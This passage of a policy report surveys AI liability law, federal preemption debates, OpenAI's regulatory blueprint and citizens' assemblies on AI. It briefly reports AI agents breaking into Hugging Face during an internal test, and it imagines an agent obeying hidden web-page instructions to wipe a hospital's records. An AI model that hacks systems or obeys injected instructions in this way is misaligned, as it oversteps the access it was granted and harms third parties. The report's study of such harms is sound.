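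Ordinary confidentiality agreements still restrict what employees can tell the press or the public. Shares that employees have yet to earn also deter them from speaking up. Someone expecting $3 million of shares over the next two years would normally lose them on dismissal, and might need years to win a retaliation case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offsets such risks by paying whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no such reward, and its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so a share of them would be small.

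### Suing over an agent's actions

A victim who knows which company was responsible can sue it for negligence. The victim has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused damage as a result. A well-known test from a 1947 American case about a runaway barge compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $10 million monitoring system would remove a 5% chance of $500 million in damage. The expected saving is $25 million, so a company that didn't install the system would look negligent. The test is harder to apply to AI because the probability of harm is usually a guess, and each side would find an expert to support its own estimate.

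In a product-liability claim, the victim argues that the product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Some of these claims involve strict liability, under which a company can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Victims wouldn't have to argue over which precautions were reasonable, but developers would pay for some accidents they couldn't have prevented.

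Hugging Face could probably prove causation fairly easily, since OpenAI built the agents, ran them and kept transcripts, but causation will be harder to prove in other cases. Suppose a delivery company's agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and wipes a hospital's records. The hospital could blame the unknown attacker, the delivery company or the developer. To win against the developer, it might have to show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped this particular attack, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists this kind of manipulation, ambiguous instructions and software errors among the open liability questions about agents. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are common after a hack.

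The AI LEAD Act, the Durbin-Hawley bill that would classify AI systems as products, would make it somewhat easier to prove that a system was defective. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a victim could use circumstantial evidence to show a defect if such defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. A business that only used the system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026 would instead make both the developer and the business liable if both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Under that kind of joint liability, a victim can usually collect the full amount from either.

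Two newer proposals concern harm by agents more directly. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced one of them, the AI Agent Accountability Act. The act would address a gap in criminal law. Ohm pointed out that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard meant for human offenders, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the Hugging Face break-in.

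Under the bill, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* adds that the bill covers operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either. Frontier developers routinely test their models' hacking skills, so they would struggle to deny knowing about them. Most cases would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

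The other proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released in draft on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters because customers can at least rely on their contract with the developer, while a bystander like Services Australia has no contract covering a test it never agreed to.

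Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in a 2025 bill. According to PYMNTS, the bill would give developers immunity from some lawsuits when licensed professionals such as doctors used their products, provided the developers published key design information. An injured patient might then lose the chance to sue the developer.

### Existing law and the FTC inquiry

Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argues that existing law already covers much of this conduct. She points out that several judges have let lawsuits against AI companies continue past the first stage. This shows that the courts will hear such claims, though the plaintiffs still have to prove their facts. She also argues that executives can be personally liable and that prosecutors can use existing criminal law. But she doesn't think current law is enough, and suggests that Congress also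 consider mandatory testing and independent supervision.

An FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs may show how far existing law goes. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and that the agency was also expected to examine METR. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September without saying whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

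In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An unnamed source said the agency also planned to seek testimony from top executives. The subpoenas are the furthest step the FTC is publicly known to have taken. A day before news of them broke, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law.

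The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A break-in at another company during an internal test doesn't fit this definition well. A false public promise about safety would fit the ban on deception much better, which may be why the agency wanted marketing materials. The FTC usually can't impose a fine for a first violation. Many of its cases end in a settlement order, and the company faces fines if it breaks it.

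### Damage too large to pay for

Even a quick and accurate court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a $3 billion safeguard would remove that risk. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it would save money by skipping the safeguard. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

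Some frontier developers are worth far more than $100 billion, and Anthropic's shares were worth about $2 trillion in November. But a developer's share price would probably collapse after a disaster, so much of that value would be gone by the time victims sought compensation.

The nuclear industry deals with part of this problem through compulsory insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant owners must buy private cover, and after a large accident every owner contributes to a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, so victims don't depend on the finances of one company. But the law also limits the owners' liability, which means they don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

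People who doubt that lawsuits can contain catastrophic risk also point out that some harm can't be repaired. Compensation can't bring back the dead, and after a successful coup there might be no independent court left to sue in. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful, but only if its managers take an unlikely disaster seriously and expect to be held responsible for it.

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making companies pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. If a small accident showed that a company had taken a much larger risk of this kind, a court could add punitive damages to reflect it. Suppose a break-in did $1 million of damage, and a jury found that the same conduct had carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The company would owe an extra $10 million. Juries would struggle to estimate such small probabilities,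 and having to pay for near misses would give companies another reason to hide them.

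## Legislatures, elections and industry influence

Courts, inspectors and auditors apply standards that others set. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a licensed auditor would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but Congress would have chosen that test and could later make it stricter. Voters who dislike the test can remove the legislators who chose it, but they can't remove an auditor or the head of an AI company.

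### What only a legislature can do

A legislature can create an agency that the next administration can't easily reshape. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, without an act of Congress. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year later it still lacked formal authorisation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise CAISI and allow it $100 million a year for three years. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills, and could underfund the agency even after authorising it.

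Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. Hearings may change a company's behaviour before they start. Lau and colleagues report that shortly before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in early December, the company announced new export-control measures, including making some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. Nvidia had other reasons to act, including a new Commerce Department rule, so the hearings may not have been the only cause. Committees also can't order a company to withdraw a model, and an executive who defies a subpoena may be able to use the courts to delay complying for months.

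Passing a law is much harder. In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if they all voted together. If every member voted, overriding a veto by President Trump would take 31 votes beyond the Democrats' own in the House and 11 in the Senate. According to AP, Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry.

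Committees also compete for control of AI policy. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees, either of which could hold it up. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, hasn't ruled out a single select committee on AI. But according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues, some Democrats due to lead existing committees didn't want to give up their share of AI policy and lobbied against a new committee. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI but lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

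Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several plans. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Senator Mark Warner would have the government's standards agency lead the testing and verification of models. He calls this the SAFE AI Act, but it appears to be separate from the House outline of the same name. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them.

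### What voters decided in November 2026

Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, so the 56% could include both voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of losing control of advanced AI. A major factor also need not be the main one, and CBS News (2026) concluded from its own exit polls that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump, with the economy a large part of it.

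According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), communities in ten states voted on 41 local data-centre measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings on large industrial projects. Many of the approved measures apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or for a limited period, such as 180 days. But the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, each with more than three quarters of the vote. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), a Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

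These results are legally binding, unlike an opinion poll, but they govern land and electricity rather than AI models. A developer that can't build in one town can try another or rent existing computers. National Law Review expects existing data centres to face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents. The bans could therefore help the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

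Most people who oppose data centres also seem to have local reasons. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opponents were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics, but this correlation can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

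The ballot measures are therefore weak evidence of what voters want done about frontier models. The September AP-NORC poll, in which most Americans said AI was developing too fast, is better evidence because it asked about AI itself. AP also reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. But legislators can't tell from these answers whether people would prefer government inspectors or licensed auditors, or how much of AI's benefits they would give up for more safety.

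### One national rule or a federal floor

Congress also has to decide how a federal law would affect state laws. The federal law could set a ceiling, barring states from adding stricter requirements, or a floor, allowing them to do so.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President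 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure may work even without that authority. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

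The table compares three federal texts, all from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan or, in the last case, Trahan alone.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | State rules that would give way | State rules that would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, released in June | Rules that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Rules on the use or deployment of AI; general laws |
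| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July | New duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protections for minors; state procurement |
| Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act | Summary published on 19 November; full text not released | Rules less protective than the bill | Rules more protective than the bill |

Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. But according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft didn't distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*,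 Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption.

The industry mainly argues that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, says conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

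That argument is weaker for frontier models, because laws like SB 53 impose their main duties on a few very large developers. The state laws also have a lot in common. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, compared six state bills on frontier AI with international and industry frameworks. It found that all of them require a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks, although they differ on definitions and on who has to comply.

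Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes broad preemption. He says of the proposed freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A person can therefore support a strong national law and still want states to be able to go further, in case Congress is slow to respond to a new danger.

Even with a federal floor, someone must decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law requires developers to report every serious incident within 72 hours, while a state law allows 15 days but also covers near misses. If courts compared each duty separately, a developer might have to meet the federal deadline for serious incidents and also report near misses to the state. If courts compared the laws as a whole, the outcome would be much harder to predict. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying in the statute how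 courts should compare the laws.

### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, called "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviews each provision in a paper of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois and then preempt state rules on the same risks.

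The blueprint mostly uses "democratic" to mean that representative government makes the rules. It says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the safeguards, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development. Officials would also learn far more than they do now, because CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement.

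But CAISI couldn't approve or block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would also write its own safety framework, hire its own auditor and decide what to redact from its public reports. Nobody outside the company would gain the power to slow a training run, despite what the blueprint says about pace. Congress could pass another law, but probably not in time to stop a particular model.

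Khan acknowledges that leaving the decision with the company has the advantage of not putting a single government censor between a developer and its customers. But then nobody could stop a release after a bad result, and liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo it. She suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Anthropic proposed in June that the government be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, so the industry doesn't have a single position.

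The timing of preemption is another weakness. Several of the tests and institutions the blueprint relies on don't exist yet, including an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. If Congress displaced state laws before these were ready, developers could go several years without working state or federal rules. A statute could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating.

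Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its measurements with the developers. This could matter more than the wording of the law, because whoever defines the measure of a dangerous ability largely decides when the legal duties apply. The companies hold much of the technical knowledge. Khan agrees that some industry input is therefore unavoidable, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say on what counts as dangerous.

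### Lobbying and election money

Developers may already have influenced state laws. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. But legislators may have preferred duties that companies had already shown they could carry out, and Illinois still went on to require audits.

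The election figures are less reliable. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, spent $474 million backing Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the 2026 elections. That total covers far more than AI policy. It also reports a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners on the ballot measures by about 100 to 1. The claim comes from one side of the dispute, and only filings with state and local election offices could confirm it. If it is roughly right, the industry's much larger spending did not overcome local opposition in these votes.

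Money may have more influence on obscure provisions than on a ballot question. Some of the political money comes from AI developers on opposing sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

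Public records show only part of the industry's political influence. Federal political funds known as super PACs have to name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but non-profit groups that campaign on issues often don't have to. Companies that lobby must file quarterly reports listing their spending and the bills they discussed. These reports don't include the wording a company asked for, so a voter can't tell from them which clause came from a lobbyist.

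### Making legislators less dependent on developers

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the 1970s and wrote studies for committees under a board with equal numbers from each party. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when it cost a little over $20 million a year. The Government Accountability Office has since built up a science and technology team, but it also serves many other areas of policy. A small permanent AI staff could check a company's claim that a proposed test was impossible, or explain what a definition left out.

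The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans a more informal response to AI incidents. It would draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and advise Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. This could be quick, but some of those contacts may work for the company responsible. Permanent staff would also need rules on recent employment and shareholdings, since many qualified people come from the same few developers.

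A cheaper option would be for Congress to require companies to publish any bill text they give to legislators or their staff, such as the draft that Anthropic shared privately. This would reveal only part of the industry's influence, because lobbyists could still make suggestions by phone.

Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, are useful when nobody knows how long a rule will stay suitable. But they also let opponents end a law by doing nothing. Roll Call reported in June that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. Putting an expiry date on federal preemption of state laws would be safer than putting one on safety duties, because a deadlock would then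 restore the states' powers and leave the safeguards in place.

Public comment lets people outside the companies challenge a draft regulation before it becomes binding. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would require public comment for all regulations under the act. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't mention such a process.

Comments may already have improved the bill. Obernolte and Trahan invited feedback on their June draft, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against its three-year freeze. The July bill had narrower preemption. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the change after what she called "substantial engagement and feedback". But the June draft ran to 269 pages, and few people without a professional interest in AI have time to read and answer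 a document that long.

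## Citizens' assemblies and other public deliberation

A government can get informed public comments on a long bill by paying a small group of ordinary people to study it. A citizens' assembly is such a group, chosen by lot to mirror the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Governments have used assemblies for advice on abortion, climate policy and, more recently, AI. AI developers have tried cheaper online methods, mostly to ask the public how their chatbots should behave.

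### From the question to the official reply

An assembly starts with a question, which the sponsor usually writes. "What should we do about AI?" is too broad to produce useful advice. "What should a developer have to show before releasing a model that could help someone attack a power grid?" is narrow enough to answer, and the answer depends on people's values as well as on facts.

The organisers then invite thousands of people at random. They draw the members from those who volunteer, using quotas so that the assembly matches the population on features such as age, sex and education. Choosing representatives by lot is called sortition.

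Members usually meet over several weekends. They question experts and interest groups, then discuss the issue in small groups. A facilitator at each table keeps a few confident people from doing all the talking. The groups draft recommendations, and the whole assembly votes on them. The sponsor then replies, ideally by accepting or rejecting each recommendation and giving reasons.

### Why the lottery isn't equal

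Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, explain that quotas almost always give volunteers unequal chances of selection, because some groups volunteer more than others. Suppose 300 people volunteer for 30 places, and 225 of the volunteers have degrees, but only 40% of the population does. The quotas therefore reserve 12 places for graduates and 18 for everyone else. A graduate's chance is 12 in 225, or about 5%, and a non-graduate's is 18 in 75, or 24%. Without quotas, every volunteer would have a 10% chance, but about three quarters of the members would be graduates.

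Selection gets harder with several quotas, because each member counts towards all of them. Older selection programs added members one at a time, choosing at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid assembly, but it didn't control each person's overall chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program, LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies, and in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance of serving.

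Their own program, LEXIMIN, instead builds a set of whole assemblies that each satisfy the quotas. It gives each assembly a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of serving gets as high a chance as the quotas allow. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible, and so on. Finally, it draws one assembly at random using these probabilities. In the largest example, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The least favoured volunteer had at most a 0.03% chance under LEGACY and a 2.6% chance under LEXIMIN.

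Later work has found weaknesses in LEXIMIN. A graduate in the example above could more than quadruple their chance of selection by claiming not to have a degree. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), LEXIMIN is especially vulnerable to such lies because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that many different lotteries can give every volunteer the same chance, so details of the software determine which one the organisers use. It proposes the most random lottery that satisfies the quotas.

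Quotas also protect only the groups that organisers specify. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that an assembly with the right numbers of women and young people may still have too few young women. Selection algorithms can choose only from people who responded to the invitation, so an assembly on AI could match the population on age and education and still consist mostly of people who already care about the subject.

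An assembly's size also affects whether it includes people with minority views. If 5% of the population holds a view, a random group of 40 has about a 13% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.95^40). With 150 members, that chance is below 0.1%.

### Mapping opinions online

Polis, an open-source website, lets far more people take part, but they can't talk to one another. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The software uses the table to place people who voted alike close together on a map and then divides the map into groups.

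Polis can then rank the statements by their support across all groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (agree + 1)/(seen + 2), where "agree" is the number who agreed and "seen" is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. It multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's score. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only two people in a group have seen a statement and both agree, the estimate is 75% rather than 100%.

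Suppose there are two groups, of 40 and 20 people, and everyone votes on both statements below.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 40 | Agree in the group of 20 | Total agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 5 | 37 of 60 (62%) | 33/42 × 6/22 = 0.21 |
| B | 24 | 12 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 25/42 × 13/22 = 0.35 |

Statement B ranks higher than A because a majority in both groups accepts it. A simple count would have narrowly favoured A, which most of the smaller group doesn't support.

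This protects minorities, but it also gives each group, however small, something close to a veto, so vague statements that nobody minds can score well. Scores from different conversations aren't comparable, because each extra group lowers the product. A statement with 80% support in every group would score about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

### What AI developers asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Removing duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant left 275 statements.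 The researchers took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. Anthropic's existing "constitution", the written principles it used to train its Claude models, had the same number.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics as the other model. But the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

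The public-constitution model was for research only. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team produced it with help from the model and a few outside experts, but without the public. She also reports that Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week in 2025. That sample leaves out everyone who doesn't use Claude.

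In 2023, OpenAI gave grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Its next attempt was more systematic. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choice. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave.

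The people and the AI model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes to the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest after an internal review. In that review, OpenAI considered, for example, whether a more permissive rule could make mass manipulation easier.

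The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the AI model that applied the rules had been trained partly on data about human preferences, which might be why it agreed with people. OpenAI also never asked the participants whether its final changes matched what they meant. The participants didn't discuss anything with one another, so this was a survey with written explanations rather than a deliberation.

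Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run Meta's first community forum in 2022, on harassment in virtual reality. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the issue in small online groups, according to Landemore. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, covered generative AI. Each had more than 1,000 participants, who considered questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Stanford's method surveys people before and after the discussion, so researchers can see how their opinions change. But the results only inform Meta's product and policy decisions, as Ovadya and colleagues note, and outsiders can't easily trace a particular decision to a forum.

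The Collective Intelligence Project now runs its own series, the Global Dialogues. In each round, roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries go online to answer open-ended questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. The project publishes the data, but no developer or government has to act on it. The series is separate from the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to have a formal role.

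### Assemblies that advised governments

Taiwan has the clearest case of public deliberation on AI leading to a law. In early 2024, fake advertisements made with AI were spreading on social media, many using famous people's faces to promote scams. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do, and chose 447 people to mirror the population. They met online in groups of ten. An idea advanced only if its author could convince the other nine members of the group. AI only helped run the discussions.

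According to *Interview with Indo Pacific journalists* (2025), their proposals included labelling every advertisement as a probable scam unless the person shown in it had digitally signed it, and making platforms liable for harm caused by unsigned advertisements. (Tang gives the numbers there as 100,000 messages and 450 members.) The legislature passed a law on digital signatures in May and one against fraud in July. The following year, in remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Tang said no deepfake advertisements were left on social media in Taiwan.

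The speed is impressive, but these figures come from the minister who ran the process. Legislators might have acted against scams anyway, and only an independent count could show that the advertisements had disappeared. Almost everyone opposes fraud, so agreement on it is much easier than it would be on how fast companies should develop AI.

Newer European assemblies have considered AI more broadly. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals in November 2025, after a survey of 734 people. The university centre that sponsored the assembly can't carry out most such proposals itself. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people asked for strong laws on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Two reports from an Irish parliamentary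 committee, the second in June 2026, have since recommended a full citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In November 2026, about 150 randomly chosen EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on protecting democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The citizens presented them to Henna Virkkunen, whose officials were also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI agents. AI was one of many topics, and the Commission promised only that the recommendations would inform its work.

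### AI as mediator or stand-in

Good facilitators are expensive, and each can help only a few people at a time. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second predicted how much each member would support them. The members read the most promising drafts and wrote criticisms, which the first model used to revise the statement.

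*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those human mediators wrote from the same opinions. It also reports that the AI's statements took account of dissenting views and didn't simply reflect the majority's. The modest lead shows that people liked the AI's wording slightly better, but not that it led to better decisions.

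Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought discussion should be designed to reach consensus, and that a system built to do so may interfere with people's freedom to reason together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) takes a more modest view of "common ground", in which people can accept a statement for the sake of the discussion without deeply believing it. A mediator could also report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Legislators working on AI policy might find a clear account of the disagreement more useful than a statement bland enough for everyone to sign.

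An AI mediator may also introduce its own biases. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Human facilitators with strong views pose a similar problem, but one model could facilitate thousands of groups at once.

Even with an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies limited human attention as the remaining obstacle and considers letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a similar idea with 746 participants. Each had an agent that argued for their views in discussions with other people's agents. The study compared this with giving opinions to a single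 AI model and with taking part directly.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Using agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. For example, if people had rated their satisfaction 4.0 with the single model and 5.0 with direct participation, they would have rated it about 4.7 with agents.

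More worryingly, an agent had more influence if its instructions told it to be wordier or less cooperative. People who were good at writing instructions could therefore get more than an equal say. An assembly facilitator can ask a domineering member to let others speak, and a system of agents would need an equivalent. People who use agents also don't hear the evidence or the other side's arguments themselves, so they have less reason to change their minds.

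### Advice or binding power

Ovadya and colleagues propose six "Democracy Levels" to describe how much power a company or government has handed over. The table applies them to rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes the rules alone. |
| 1 | The public makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them. |
| 2 | The public writes the actual rules. They take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria set beforehand. |
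| 3 | The public's rules are binding if they are feasible and within the agreed subject. |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model. |
| 5 | Public institutions also decide when and how to use such processes. |

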